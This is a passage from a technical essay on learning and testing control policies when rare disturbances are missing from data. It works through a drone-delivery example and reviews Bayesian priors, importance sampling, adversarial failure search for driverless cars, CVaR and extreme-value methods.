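Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior, which pulls the most extreme estimates back towards what seemed plausible beforehand. Ben-Haim notes that this removes the optimiser's curse, but asks where the necessary probabilities would come from.

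The same method answers the problem of zero probability. A Bayesian who thinks severe gusts are possible does not assign them a probability of zero just because they are absent from the record. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand, as a common approach in safety work. After n flights with k severe gusts, it gives the estimate:

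P-hat(severe gust) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

For 10,000 flights without a severe gust, this estimate is about 1 in 10,000. The fast route then averages about $0, so the company chooses the cautious route. The estimate is five times too high, but it leads the company to the right choice, while counting gusts in the same records leads it to the wrong one.

The protection ends after about 100,000 flights without a severe gust, when the estimate falls below 1 in 100,000 and the company switches to the fast route. About 14% of records that long contain no severe gust.

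Other priors can lead to the wrong choice sooner. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* considers a new contrast agent for X-rays, where the old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. The paper's prior for the new agent has the same average, with a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.75%. If the company used this prior for severe gusts, it would start with a cautious estimate, 75 times the true rate. After 10,000 clean flights, however, its estimate would be about 4 in a million, a fifth of the true rate, and it would choose the fast route. The estimate falls this far because the prior puts most of its probability on rates very close to zero and a little on much higher ones, and a clean record rules out the higher ones.

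The company might try to be safe by using the upper limit from the rule of three instead of an average estimate. The same paper shows how that can backfire. One author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule of three's upper limit on the rate of false alarms put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while using the average estimate from an informed prior put it at 5.3%. The upper limit was the less cautious choice because overstating the rate of false alarms made the disorder look less likely.

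People who assess the safety of driverless cars have the same difficulty. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusions are "seriously sensitive" to the prior. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) finds that the Jeffreys prior requires less test driving than a flat one, but concludes that using Bayesian statistics doesn't by itself justify less test driving.

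In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor does not have to specify a full prior. They state only the beliefs they are prepared to defend, and the method finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least support to the safety claim. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies this method to software that can fail through false alarms or misses.

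For the drones, suppose the company is 90% sure before collecting any data that severe gusts occur on no more than 1 flight in 100,000. The worst compatible prior puts 90% probability on that rate and 10% on a rate of about 1 in 9,000. The higher rate is dangerous, but it would still leave a one-in-three chance of 10,000 clean flights. After a clean record, the estimated rate is 14 in a million, the fast route averages $8.60, and the method chooses the cautious route. This is the right choice, even though the true rate is twice the limit the company was 90% sure of. The method would have chosen wrongly if the company had been 90% sure of a rate no higher than 1 in a million, because the estimate would then have been only about 5 in a million.

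All these methods require someone to name the hazard first, and a hazard that no one lists gets no probability. The total probability also depends on how many hazards are listed. After a clean record, a uniform prior gives "severe gust" a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the company lists severe gusts from the north, south, east and west as four hazards, each with its own uniform prior, the total is 4 in 10,000, although the weather has not changed.

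### Policies that generalise to unseen cases

We have assumed so far that a policy's behaviour in severe gusts is unrelated to its behaviour in ordinary ones. In practice, a learned policy may generalise to similar cases, and designers can try to make it act cautiously in unfamiliar ones.

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, trained a system to recognise handwritten digits. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for an eleventh action, which represented asking for help. They then tested it on pictures of clothing, for which no digit is correct. A single neural network, trained to predict rewards, picked the help action less than 2% of the time. It had learned that some digit usually earns a high reward, so it nearly always predicted a higher reward for one of the ten digits than for asking for help.

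Their alternative trains many networks on the same data from different starting values. The networks agree on digits and tend to disagree on unfamiliar pictures. The system repeatedly draws 20 of the networks at random and improves its policy against the one that predicts the lowest reward. This method is closely related to CVaR, which averages over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. When the system planned for one picture at a time, it asked for help on 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters. It asked on less than 2% of digits, so the caution rarely interfered in familiar cases. When it planned a single policy for a whole set of pictures, the figures fell to 29% for clothing and between 3% and 6% for letters.

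A second experiment is closer to the drone example. A simulated car earned reward for distance and lost it for hitting obstacles. In training, the obstacles appeared only beside the road. Mohammedalamen and colleagues then put obstacles on the road. The ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training. The cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles.

This is good evidence that a system need not act recklessly when an event is missing from its data. But the caution depended on some of the networks predicting a penalty, since otherwise there would have been no low reward to plan against. The car had hit obstacles off the road in training, and some of the networks predicted that hitting one on the road would be bad too. The penalty was new only for that place, much as some of the record temperatures in the weather tests were new for one city but not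 for others. In the digit task, the caution also disappeared when the system had only 1% of the training data, because the networks hadn't learned that asking for help reliably brings reward.

The method accounted for uncertainty only in the reward. Mohammedalamen and colleagues assumed that it had a correct model of how the car would move in every situation, including the new ones, which they describe as a strong assumption. The delivery company, by contrast, knows exactly what a crash costs but not how often a gust will cause one.

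### Limits on expected cost

Many designers add a separate limit on harm. They usually use a constrained Markov decision process, in which every step has a cost as well as a reward. The designer chooses a number d (not a disturbance here) and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d.

If the company knows the true distribution, a limit on the crash rate solves the problem of the $20,000 crash. A limit of one crash per million flights rules out the fast route, which has 20 per million, however much it earns.

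The limit applies to an average, though, and *SteinGate* (2026) objects that a policy can therefore offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. The worst 10% of runs had average costs of 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also broke the limit on average, so they do not show that meeting it is insufficient. The clearest example of a policy that met the limit but still had severe failures came from an algorithm called CPO. Its average cost on one task was 19, but its worst runs averaged 139. It also earned little reward, 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best algorithms.

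Stronger penalties did not help on the navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming examined further, because the reward fell to almost nothing before the worst runs came within the limit. But on two simulated walking and running tasks, several methods, including ordinary ones trained with a lower limit than the real one, brought the worst runs within the limit and kept a high reward. Each evaluation used 100 runs, so even the successes provide no evidence about failures as rare as 1 in 50,000.

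The larger difficulty is that the company has to estimate the expected cost from P-hat. If the record contains no severe gusts, the estimated number of crashes on the fast route is zero, so the route passes a limit of one crash per million flights, or even one per billion. Tightening the limit has no effect, just as raising the price of a crash had none, because the estimate is already zero.

Some methods allow for uncertainty in the model. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw many versions of the dynamics f that are consistent with the data, and accept a policy only if its expected cost stays within the limit in every version. They prove that the limit then holds throughout learning with high probability. They write that "no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions". Their method assumes a policy known to be safe at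 the start, a bound on how far the true f can be from the initial model, and disturbances that are independent and Gaussian.

The Gaussian assumption can be relaxed only to distributions with similarly thin tails, and the system may then need far more data. The proof therefore covers errors in the learned f but not a heavy tail in d.

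## Training and testing on rare disturbances more often than they occur

A disturbance can be missing from training even when the designer knows exactly how likely it is. Suppose the delivery company buys a simulator that draws gusts from the true distribution P, and a drone learns to fly in it by trial and error. Severe gusts occur on only 1 simulated flight in 50,000, so the drone gets almost no practice with them. The obvious remedy is to make the simulator produce them more often.

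### The curse of rarity

A neural network learns through many small adjustments. At each step, the training program averages over a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, which is the direction of change in the network's parameters that would raise the expected reward fastest. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that if only rare events carry useful information, noise from the ordinary examples hides that information.

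They prove a theorem about the size of this effect. Call the probability of a rare event p, and let Y be the amount that one example contributes to the gradient estimate. The usual estimate averages Y over the whole batch. A second estimate, from the same batch, sets Y to zero for every ordinary example before averaging. Under two assumptions, both estimates are correct on average, and:

variance of the usual estimate ≥ (1/p) × variance of the rare-only estimate

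For the severe gust, the factor is 50,000. (Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but they measure rarity by the number of zeros in 1/p, so this is the same result.)

Suppose each ordinary flight pushes some parameter up or down by 1 at random, while each flight with a severe gust pushes it up by 1. The true gradient is then 0.00002. With a batch of 10,000 flights, the usual estimate has a typical error of 0.01, which is 500 times the true gradient. The rare-only estimate has a typical error of about 0.000045.

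The first assumption is that the contributions of ordinary examples average exactly zero. This is plausible for Liu and Feng's task, which is teaching simulated cars to provoke a crash in a car under test. Ordinary traffic contains little information about how to do that, and they point out that an average close to zero is good enough. The assumption is much less plausible for the drone, which learns from ordinary flights how to deliver a parcel on time. If the training program ignored those flights, the drone might learn to survive gusts but not to deliver parcels.

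The second assumption is that the average of Y² is the same for rare and ordinary examples. Liu and Feng argue that this is roughly true early in training, when the network's parameters are still random. It fails badly if the contributions are proportional to the money at stake. A $100,000 crash then contributes 10,000 times as much as a $10 delivery. The rare flights account for nearly all the variance of both estimates, so the factor drops from 50,000 to about 1.0005.

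Discarding ordinary flights removes noise, but even when both assumptions hold, the rare-only estimate still depends on the batch containing a severe gust. In 82% of batches of 10,000 flights there is none, so the estimate is zero. In the example, the estimate's typical error is still more than twice the true gradient.

Liu and Feng also observe that the problem gets harder as a system gets safer. A drone that crashes on 1 flight in 1,000 will crash about ten times in 10,000 simulated flights. Once it crashes on only 1 in 50,000, collecting ten crashes to learn from takes about 500,000 flights. The company can partly avoid this by collecting severe gusts instead of crashes, since gusts do not become rarer as the drone improves. This works less well in traffic, because a careful driver also gets into fewer dangerous situations.

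According to Liu and Feng, standard methods for unbalanced data can usually handle up to about 1,000 ordinary examples per rare one, but safety-critical driving tasks often have more than a million.

### Rare disturbances and rare responses

Training on severe gusts is of limited use if the drone never tries the right response to them. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a good response has to succeed before reinforcement learning makes it a habit.

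They used small language models that play a text puzzle. A locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. The key normally works four times out of five. But on 5% of chests the lock has changed, and only the hammer works. After two failures with the key, the chance that the lock has changed is 57%, and the hammer is the better choice.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues first trained the models on 9 million games played by a scripted player, which let them control how often the games showed a timely switch to the hammer. They then used reinforcement learning. Each model made a group of attempts at the same puzzle, and the training program favoured the attempts that did better than the group's average. A group had no effect on training if all its attempts failed or all succeeded.

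When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures in the original games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. In those 90 runs, reinforcement learning cut the probability of the switch by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

The best predictor of whether a run would learn the switch was the expected number of successful groups, meaning groups in which at least one attempt switched to the hammer and won. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could calculate this number before the reinforcement learning began. Runs had a 10% chance of learning the switch with about 10 expected successful groups, a 50% chance with 35 and a 90% chance with 80. No run had learned the switch at 1 in 232, but with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs did, almost exactly as many as predicted.

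Dividing the same total number of attempts into smaller groups also helped. With groups of 4 or 16, 9 of 10 runs succeeded, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256, because a second success in a group adds little to the first. Repeating the same 400 puzzles eight times raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 10 to all 10. A designer with few examples of a rare disturbance may therefore benefit from repeating them, although the repetition here also meant eight times as many attempts.

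In most runs, the model learned to switch tools either for all nine pairs of obstacles and tools in the test or for none. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the general habit from the other obstacles. Liu and Feng likewise list better generalisation among the possible remedies for rarity, noting that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours.

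The models had at most 85 million parameters, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues say that the threshold of 35 is specific to their puzzles and training method. A lower learning rate doubled or tripled it. The reason for counting successes applies more widely. Suppose the right response to a severe gust is to turn into the wind and descend, and an untrained drone does this in 1 severe gust out of 100. It succeeds once in 5 million simulated flights, so 35 successes would take 175 million. If the company puts a severe gust into every second flight, 35 successes take only 7,000 flights. The drone still fails in 99 out of 100 severe gusts, because adding gusts does not make it more likely to respond correctly to each one.

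Showing the system the right response directly can help with that. *RefineDrive* (2026) describes a training program that runs a driving model's planned paths in a simulator, collects the ones that fail, and trains the model on corrected versions of them before starting reinforcement learning.

### Importance sampling

Producing severe gusts more often changes the question that a simulation answers. If half the simulated flights contain one, the crash rate in the simulator will be far higher than in service. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each flight a weight, equal to the true probability of its disturbance divided by the altered one. With Q for the altered distribution:

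estimated crash probability = average over flights of [P(d) / Q(d)] × (1 for a crash, 0 otherwise)

Suppose the company has taught its drone to survive some severe gusts on the fast route and wants to know how many crashes remain. It simulates 1,000 flights, 500 of them with a severe gust, and the drone crashes on 150. Each crash gets a weight of 0.00002 / 0.5, or 0.00004, so the estimate is:

150 × 0.00004 / 1,000 = 0.000006, or 6 crashes per million flights

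The typical error of this estimate is about 7.5%. The company would have to simulate about 29 million flights to reach the same precision without altering the distribution. The reduction in simulations is larger for rarer events. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calculates that ordinary sampling takes about 100 billion runs to measure a failure probability of one in a billion to within 10%.

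The weighted estimate is correct on average as long as Q gives some probability to every disturbance that can cause a failure. The best Q produces only failures, each in proportion to its true probability. Calculating this Q requires the failure probability that the simulation is supposed to find, so in practice people look for a Q that comes close.

The same weights can be used in training, depending on what the designer wants. With them, the drone still maximises expected reward under P, so it still accepts crashes if the penalty for them is small enough, but it learns about severe gusts from far more examples. Without them, it learns to fly as if every second flight met a severe gust. This makes it more cautious, but how cautious depends on an arbitrary choice of Q, and it may perform much worse in ordinary conditions.

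### Driverless cars in hostile traffic

Choosing Q is simple when a disturbance is a single gust, but harder in traffic, where the disturbance is everything the surrounding vehicles do, moment by moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, and with what probability. The rest of the traffic behaved naturally.

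Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. Their method, dense reinforcement learning, drops the uneventful moments and joins the critical ones together, so the network learns only from those. In a preliminary experiment, the network controlled the eight nearest cars, each with 33 possible actions every tenth of a second, and earned a reward for causing a crash. It learned to cause crashes after the method discarded 99.3% of the time steps, while a network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on all the data made no progress.

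The main experiment used the network with importance sampling to measure the crash rate as precisely as possible. On 400-metre stretches of a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed in about 1 in 6 million natural tests and about 1 in 300 tests in the altered traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the tests. Measuring the rate to within 30% took 190 million natural tests but about 91,000 altered ones, or about 2,100 times fewer.

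Feng and colleagues also drove a real car around two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car perceived. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. With natural traffic, each track would have required more than 20 million tests.

These savings were a large advance for testing, but they apply to a simulation of natural traffic, which Feng and colleagues built from recorded driving. They call their estimate unbiased because it has the same average as a test in that simulation. If dangerous driving is less common in the recordings than on real roads, both estimates will understate it. The tests varied other vehicles and the layout of the road, but not the weather. Feng and colleagues suggest adding weather by collecting large amounts of data on it, but the rarest conditions would again be hard to estimate.

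### Training with near misses

Near misses, like crashes, provide information about danger. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues for adding them to the data and defines them as cases where a model's estimated probability of a crash is above some threshold. One large study of everyday driving recorded hundreds of crashes but thousands of near misses.

Liu's group at the University of Michigan has since trained a driving system on both crashes and near misses. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, an announcement of the 2026 study, near misses are a thousand times more common than crashes in simulated tests. It reports that adding them improved the vehicle's safety performance by 90% at the university's test track. The announcement leaves out how the researchers measured safety and how often the vehicle crashed before and after, and a 90% improvement is a much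 weaker result if the vehicle crashed often to begin with.

Still, the explanation for the benefit is plausible. Liu points out that the vehicle in a near miss got through the situation successfully. A learner can find out what to avoid from a crash, but a near miss also includes a response that worked. The puzzle experiment suggests that reinforcement learning depends on such successes.

The announcement's ratio of a thousand to one is far higher than the roughly ten to one in the study of everyday driving. This may be partly because the two use different definitions of a near miss. A looser definition gives more examples, but they resemble crashes less. For the delivery company, a gust between 17 and 20 m/s might count. If the tail has a shape of +0.1, these gusts are about five times as common as severe ones, and a drone that learns to handle them has probably learned something about stronger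 gusts. But it may learn nothing from them about other hazards. A bird that passes a metre from the drone is also a near miss, but only a drone with a suitable sensor would record it.

Liu also describes a "seesaw problem", in which developers train a system to handle one kind of failure and later find a different side of the same problem, or an entirely new one. Dangerous examples collected for an old version of the system may therefore miss the new version's weaknesses, and the developers have to look for failures again.

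*World Engine* (2026) instead synthesises high-stakes encounters, because recorded driving contains too few, and trains existing driving models further on them. Like the generated storms from Texas, these encounters can be useful for practice even if no one knows how often they would happen.

### Searching for failures

A company that doesn't know which disturbances will make its drone fail can use a program to search for them. The program treats the disturbances as moves in a game. At each moment it receives the drone's state and chooses a disturbance, and it scores well if the drone fails.

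A program that only tries to cause failures may keep finding the same one, such as the most likely or the first it found. Corso and colleagues therefore built a search that aims to produce failures in proportion to their true probabilities, so that it can also serve as Q in importance sampling. The search starts with disturbances close to their natural distribution, simulates many runs, ranks them by how close they came to failure, and shifts towards the disturbances in the worst runs. It repeats these steps, requiring runs to come a little closer to failure each time, so it can move towards failures that it would almost never meet by chance.

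They tested the search on a simulated controller that balances a pendulum while random forces push it. In the version with continuous forces, the pendulum fell over in about 1 run out of 51,000, almost the same frequency as the severe gust. Each method had 50,000 runs to estimate this rate, and Corso and colleagues repeated every experiment ten times:

| Method | Average size of the error | Average over- or underestimate |
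|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 103% | +43% |
| One learned search | 51% | −51% |
| Two learned searches together | 10% | −4% |
| Four learned searches together | 14% | +2% |

Ordinary sampling would produce only one failure in 50,000 runs on average, so its estimates varied widely. The single search produced many failures but missed about half of the true risk, because the pendulum can fall left or right and the search tended to find only one direction. Two searches could each specialise in a different direction.

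This is a good result, but on a small problem, and Corso and colleagues report that their methods failed in early experiments where the program had to choose many disturbances at once, as it would have to in traffic. The methods also require a known probability distribution for the disturbances. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied related searches to the planning software of commercial driverless vehicles, which fails far less often than the driver models that such research usually tests. The searches found collisions, and the failures shared patterns that caused collisions again in similar scenarios. Preventing a search from settling on a few kinds of failure was left to future work.

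### Failures that the search overlooks

Corso and colleagues knew both ways the pendulum could fall. The harder case is a system that can fail in a way no one has thought to check. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, a study of rare events in language model output. A sampler may produce the rare event very often and still give an unreliable estimate because it neglects some of the ways the event can happen.

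Suppose ice on the rotors also causes crashes, on 20 flights per million, and never occurs on the same flight as a severe gust. An untrained drone on the fast route crashes in both, so its true crash rate is 40 per million. A search finds the gusts and shifts so far towards them that it produces one on half of its flights, but ice on only 1 flight in 100 million.

In a test of 1,000 flights, ice will almost certainly not appear, so the company will estimate about 20 crashes per million flights, half the true rate. The estimate will look precise because it rests on about 500 crashes and has an apparent error of only 3%. About once in 100,000 such tests, a flight with ice does appear. Its weight is 0.00002 divided by 0.00000001, or 2,000, which raises the estimate to about two crashes per flight. A flight can't crash twice, but these rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates and make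 the method correct on average.

Feng and colleagues saw something similar in their work on hostile traffic when they trained the network on traffic it was generating itself. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. They got correct estimates by collecting the training data with a fixed policy instead. A search can therefore produce more failures without measuring risk more accurately.

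A common safeguard is to draw some of the flights from the original distribution P. If a tenth of them come from P, no flight can have a weight above 10, so the absurd estimates disappear. The underestimate usually remains, because only 100 of 1,000 flights would come from P, and the chance that any of those 100 includes ice is 0.2%. Corso and colleagues found that this safeguard did not improve their results. They suggest this is partly because none of the samples they drew from the original distribution contained a failure.

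Running several searches from different starting points is more promising, as the pendulum example showed, because one search can find what another missed. But if all of them miss the ice, their estimates will be similar and still wrong.

### Training on catastrophes from a separate searcher

Another proposal separates the search for catastrophes from the learning. A learner must choose among several policies, and it has an exploration phase in which catastrophes do no harm, because they happen in a simulator or because people only judge what a policy would have done. A separate searcher, either a program or a team of people, supplies situations expected to cause a catastrophe. The learner measures each policy's ordinary reward on natural situations and its risk on the searcher's situations, using importance weights to correct for how the searcher chose them.

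If τ (tau) is the acceptable probability of catastrophe, the penalty for a catastrophe has to be about 1/τ to outweigh the ordinary reward. For a τ of one in a million, that is a penalty of about a million. With a standard algorithm that samples only natural situations, the number of trials that guarantees a good choice grows with the square of 1/τ. This overstates the difficulty, because by the rule of three, about 3/τ trials without a catastrophe are enough to check a single policy. For the same τ, that is still three million trials per policy.

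With the searcher, the required number of trials no longer depends on τ. The learner can cap the weighted penalties, because once a penalty is large enough to make a policy worse than a safe one, raising it further doesn't change which policy the learner chooses. The number of trials depends instead on the searcher's quality, measured by a number a. For every policy and situation, the searcher must propose the situation at least 1/a times as often as it occurs among that policy's catastrophes.

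If ice causes half of the crashes on the fast route and a is 10, at least 5% of the searcher's proposals must involve ice. If the searcher never proposes ice, no finite value of a is large enough, so the guarantee does not hold. The proof also assumes that at least one available policy never causes a catastrophe, and that the learner has access to the probabilities of natural situations.

The condition on the searcher is precise, but it is demanding because it covers every policy, including bad ones that fail in unusual ways. The searcher's estimate of how common a cause of catastrophe is can be off by a factor of ten, as long as the searcher doesn't leave out any cause.

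### Unknown probabilities and missing hazards

All the weights in these methods depend on P(d), which the delivery company does not know. In the test with 150 crashes, the correct weights gave 6 crashes per million flights. If the company takes its weights from the Gaussian fitted to its record, the same 150 crashes give 9 per billion, almost 700 times too few. If it takes them from a count with no severe gusts, the estimate is zero. Simulating more flights would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error from the wrong weights.

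But the company doesn't need weights to calculate the drone's crash rate in severe gusts, which was 150 out of 500, or 30%. It can measure this rate, and train the drone to reduce it, without knowing how often severe gusts occur. It can also simulate gusts of 25 m/s, even though it has never recorded one. If the drone learns to survive those as well, the company no longer has to estimate how often they happen. Some designers go further and train against the worst disturbance within a bound, without using probabilities.

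This is the best argument for training on rare disturbances more often than they occur, but it depends on the simulator modelling those disturbances accurately. A drone that survives a 25 m/s gust in simulation may not survive a real one. If the rotor equations come from flights in gentle wind, they may be wrong at that speed, and the drone may learn a manoeuvre that works only in the simulator.

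The search is also limited to the hazards and failures that the simulator includes. *RefineDrive* collects two kinds of failure, at-fault collisions and departures from the drivable area, because its simulator can score both. A car that stops safely but blocks an ambulance would not appear in the collection. A drone simulator that includes wind but not birds will never produce a collision with a bird.

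## Optimising for bad outcomes and for nearby distributions

The delivery company can train its drone on severe gusts only if someone thinks to put them into the simulator. Other methods change what the designer optimises, so they need no list of hazards. One kind replaces the average over all outcomes with an average over the worst ones. Another still averages over all outcomes, but under the least favourable of many distributions close to P-hat.

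### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, where a loss is a reward with the sign flipped. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, define it for a level α, which is the fraction of outcomes to leave out. An α of 0.99 keeps the worst 1%. If q(β) is the loss that a fraction β of outcomes do not exceed, then:

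CVaR = 1/(1 − α) × integral of q(β) from β = α to β = 1

Suppose a policy has ten equally likely outcomes. Eight lose nothing, one loses $20 and one loses $80, so the average loss is $10. The worst 20% consists of the last two outcomes, so the CVaR is $50. The worst 15% consists of the $80 outcome and half of the $20 one, which gives a CVaR of (10 × 80 + 5 × 20) / 15, or $60. A second policy that loses $12 every time has a higher average loss but a CVaR of $12, so a designer who minimises CVaR would choose it.

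CVaR can correct an objective that accepts too many crashes. Expected reward did so under the true distribution when a crash cost $20,000. Severe gusts occur on 1 in 50,000 flights, but on 1 in 500 of the worst 1% of flights. Over that 1%, the fast route loses an average of $30 per flight, while the cautious route still earns $9. A company that minimised CVaR would choose the cautious route.

But the company has only its record. The usual estimate of CVaR averages the largest recorded losses, so it can never exceed the worst one. With 10,000 flights, the worst 1% is the 100 largest losses, and the worst 1 in 10,000 is the single largest. Any smaller fraction gives the same figure. Changing α reweights the recorded outcomes but does not add any. If the record contains no severe gust, as happens 82% of the time, the fast route looks better at every α.

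CVaR also magnifies hazards that the company has measured well. If a battery fault wrecks 1 drone in 5,000 on either route, it wrecks 1 in 50 of the worst 1% of flights. At $100,000 a crash, the average loss across those worst flights is about $2,000, so a company that minimised CVaR alone would stop flying. The company could instead maximise expected reward and limit CVaR for safety.

### Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic

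An early method of this kind was Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, published in 2021. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method learns a distribution of the total cost of a run, approximates it with a Gaussian, and uses the CVaR of that Gaussian as its measure of safety. The "worst case" in the name is therefore a tail average. For the worst 1% of a Gaussian, this average is always 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, even though a Gaussian has no largest value.

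A CVaR computed from a fitted curve can exceed the worst recorded loss, but it is only as accurate as the curve. Under the true distribution, where a crash costs $100,000, the fast route earns an average of $8 per flight with a standard deviation of about $447. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation overstates the average loss over the worst 1% of flights, giving about $1,180 instead of $190. It greatly understates the average loss over the worst 1 flight in 100,000, giving about $2,000 instead of almost $100,000. Gao and colleagues likewise object that a Gaussian's tail thins out at the wrong rate, which matters most for small probabilities.

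### Fitting the tail during training

Gao and colleagues instead fit a generalised Pareto distribution, the curve used earlier for gusts above a threshold, to the costs of training runs. Their method, Extreme Value policy Optimization (EVO), uses the average cost as the threshold and requires:

average cost + margin from the fitted tail ≤ cost limit

The margin is set so that an excess drawn from the fitted tail is larger than the margin only with a chosen small probability. EVO also repeats the most extreme examples more often during training. It adds data from older versions of the policy to the tail fit, because extreme costs become scarcer as the policy improves.

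They tested EVO on eight simulated tasks. In four, a small robot had to reach goals or drive in circles without entering forbidden areas. In the other four, a simulated body had to move fast without breaking a speed limit. They trained each method for 10 million steps from each of six random starting points, with a cost limit of 25. They mainly compared EVO with Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, a method called CPO that limits the average cost, and two methods designed to avoid violations altogether, Saute and Simmer.

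Gao and colleagues combined reward and violation rate into one score, scaled so that five equally good methods would each get about 0.2. EVO scored highest on seven of the eight tasks. Its lead was clear on three of the navigation tasks, for example 0.275 against 0.192 for the next best method. On the other five tasks, the gap between EVO and the best other method was less than 0.01.

The paper's claim that EVO achieves zero violations rests on training curves of average cost and a theorem about the expected cost after each update. A single run can exceed a limit of 25 while the average stays below it. A second theorem puts an upper bound on the probability of such runs, but that bound is above zero.

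EVO may also learn little about the tail. The main experiments fitted the curve to 20 values, and in one task 10 were enough for good results. By Belzile and Davison's formula, 20 exceedances give a standard error of about 0.22 for a shape parameter near zero, which is too large to tell a thin tail from a heavy one. EVO also uses the average cost as its threshold, which is low for a theorem about the upper end of a distribution. Some of the benefit may therefore come just from adding a margin. The data do seem to help set the margin's size, since a version with a constant margin stayed within the limit but earned less reward.

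### Extrapolating CVaR

Pérez Mendoza and Godin use the same type of curve to calculate CVaR. If u is the threshold, σ the scale, ξ the shape, and s the fraction of losses above the threshold divided by the fraction that CVaR averages over, then:

CVaR = u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

For the gusts, u is 12 m/s, σ is 1 m/s, and 1% of flights exceed the threshold. Setting s to 100 gives the average strength of the strongest 1 gust in 10,000, which is 16.3 m/s with a shape of −0.1, 17.6 m/s with a shape near zero and 19.6 m/s with a shape of +0.1. The sorted record gives 17 m/s, its maximum. The formula can therefore give values beyond the record, but how far beyond depends on the shape, which the record barely determines. Pérez Mendoza and Godin keep the shape between 0 and 0.5, which is cautious because it never puts an upper limit on losses. If no threshold passes a test of fit, their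 program averages the largest recorded losses instead.

An earlier version of the method had to re-estimate the risk separately for each policy parameter, which is impractical for a neural network. The new version calculates the effect of all the parameters at once.

Their main test comes from finance. The seller of an option has to pay out if a share that now costs 100 ends above 140 after 63 trading days. A neural network decides every day how many shares the seller should hold to offset that payment. The simulated price mostly drifts, but on about 1 path in 40 it jumps, typically upwards by about half. One policy learned from the CVaR of sorted losses and another from the fitted tail. Both aimed to minimise the average of the worst 0.1% of losses:

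| Test and measure | Sorted losses | Fitted tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary paths, average loss | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 100,000 ordinary paths, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| 3,000 extreme paths, average loss | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 3,000 extreme paths, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| 3,000 extreme paths, largest loss | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The extreme paths are those whose payout would be in the top 0.1%. The fitted-tail policy did better on them with 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 training paths, although neither policy clearly improved as the number grew. The advantage does not show in the average over ordinary paths because so few of them are extreme.

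However, the advantage also disappeared on CVaR, the measure both policies were trained to minimise. Over four runs each, training with the fitted tail reduced it faster for about the first 15 passes through the data, but after about 20 the two methods had similar values. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that the results on extreme paths do not imply an equal reduction in overall risk.

### Were the extremes absent from training?

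In both papers, the training data came from the same simulator as the test data, with no extremes removed. A set of 50,000 training paths would contain about 50 that Pérez Mendoza and Godin would call extreme, and 400,000 would contain about 400. Their results are evidence that a fitted tail can make better use of a few dozen extreme examples.

A test like Sun and colleagues' cyclone experiment would remove every path with a jump from the training data and then evaluate the policy on jumps, which would be like the downbursts in the gust example. The method would probably do badly, because it would be fitted only to losses from gradual price movements, while nearly all the extreme payouts come from jumps.

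### The worst of many distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation starts from the possibility that P-hat is wrong. The designer defines an ambiguity set, a family of distributions close to P-hat, and chooses the policy with the highest value of:

lowest expected reward under any distribution Q in the ambiguity set

This approach is less pessimistic than planning for a single worst disturbance, because the set limits how Q can distribute probability. Whether it protects against unseen disturbances depends on which distributions the designer includes in the set.

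Minimising CVaR is a special case of optimising for the worst nearby distribution. The average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes equals the highest expected loss under any distribution Q that gives each outcome at most 100 times its estimated probability. In the ten-outcome example, the worst 20% corresponds to a limit of five times, so Q can put half its probability on the $20 loss and half on the $80 loss. However high the limit, Q must give zero probability to any disturbance whose estimated probability is zero.

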